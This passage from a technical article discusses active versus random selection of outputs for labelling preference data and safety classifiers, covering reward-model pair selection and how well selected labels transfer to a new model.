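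Active selection did help one weak model. The table shows how Gemma 2B's average accuracy on seven general tests changed after harmlessness training.

| Source of the labels | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | −9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9) | +0.1 points (0.4) |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | −12.4 points (14.1) | −0.4 points (0.8) |

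The large standard deviations show that the model collapsed in some random runs and not in others. Active selection apparently filtered out the pairs that caused the collapse. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, active selection preserved general ability better in every model, but random selection had higher win rates, so neither method was clearly better.

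Win rates were also a poor guide to quality. Models trained on DeBERTa's labels often won more than 90% of comparisons according to DeBERTa, while their accuracy on the general tests fell by more than ten points. A team that compared selection rules by win rate alone could choose a rule that damages its model.

Oh and colleagues tested one active method on two collections of prompts, and note that much larger models may behave differently. Human labels would also change the costs. If clinicians do the labelling, a method that needs half as many labels is worth 20 times the computing time. Their study found no such reduction in labels, but its labels were cheap and its pairs were not chosen to contain rare harms.

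A recent study that does report gains looks at an earlier step, the training of a reward model. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that older methods waste labels on pairs whose answer is already clear. For each pair, a reward model gives an estimated difference in reward and a margin of error. Zhao and Jun choose the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|

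Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has a difference of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. A method that uses only the margin picks the first pair, although the first response in that pair is almost certainly better. The new rule gives the pairs values of −1 and 0.3 and picks the second.

In theory, the number of labels needed can fall sharply. If 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons are clear and the other is nearly a tie, with a true difference one tenth as large, it falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 200. Zhao and Jun also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data. They leave open whether a better reward model leads to a better language model.

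The rule has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. Its margins are valid only if the model correctly specifies how the reward depends on the chosen features. If the features leave out whatever makes a response harmful, the estimate can have the wrong sign and be far from zero with a small margin, so the rule treats the question as settled.

These results suggest that a team collecting general preferences can start with random pairs of responses, since any pair gives a reviewer something to compare, and adopt an active method only if it performs better. They also suggest that a safety classifier needs some examples chosen by active selection and some chosen at random, because a random output almost never contains a rare harm.

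### Reusing the labels for a new classifier

Labels usually outlast the classifier that chose which outputs to label. The underlying model can change a lot, as it did when OpenAI replaced its moderation classifier with one based on GPT-4o. The new model may be uncertain about quite different outputs, so labels collected near the old model's decision boundary may be less useful for training it.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this by training one model on data that another had selected. They used three kinds of classifier on four text datasets and averaged ten runs for each combination. The figures below are for film reviews, with 20% of the pool labelled.

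| Model trained on the labels | Random choice | Chosen by support vector machine | Chosen by convolutional network | Chosen by LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 68.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional network | 69.4% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| LSTM, a network that reads words in order | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |

The LSTM did worse with data that either of the other models had chosen than with random data. Across all four datasets at this budget, training a model on its own choices beat training it on random data in 10 of 12 cases, while training it on another model's choices did so in only 10 of 24. Most of the differences were only a point or two.

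The problem doesn't always arise. On two datasets for finding names of people and places in text, training on data chosen by a different model worked better than training on random data in all four cases at the same budget. In Prabhu and colleagues' large text classification study, described earlier, a bigger model did well when trained on texts chosen by the small FastText classifier.

Labels selected using one pretrained language model can also transfer poorly to another. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that BERT and ELECTRA, two models of similar size and ability, could not replace each other as the model that chooses the data. A team therefore can't assume that labels will transfer well just because the new model resembles the old one.

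Before switching models, the team can test its old labels by training the new model twice, once on labels from randomly selected outputs and once on an equal number from actively selected outputs, and comparing the results on a random test set. If the actively selected data does worse, the team can reduce its share of the training data. The team should also score all the old randomly selected outputs with the new model, because some confident misses will have disappeared and new ones may have appeared. Both tests require a record of how each output was selected, because without one the team can't tell which labels came from the random share.
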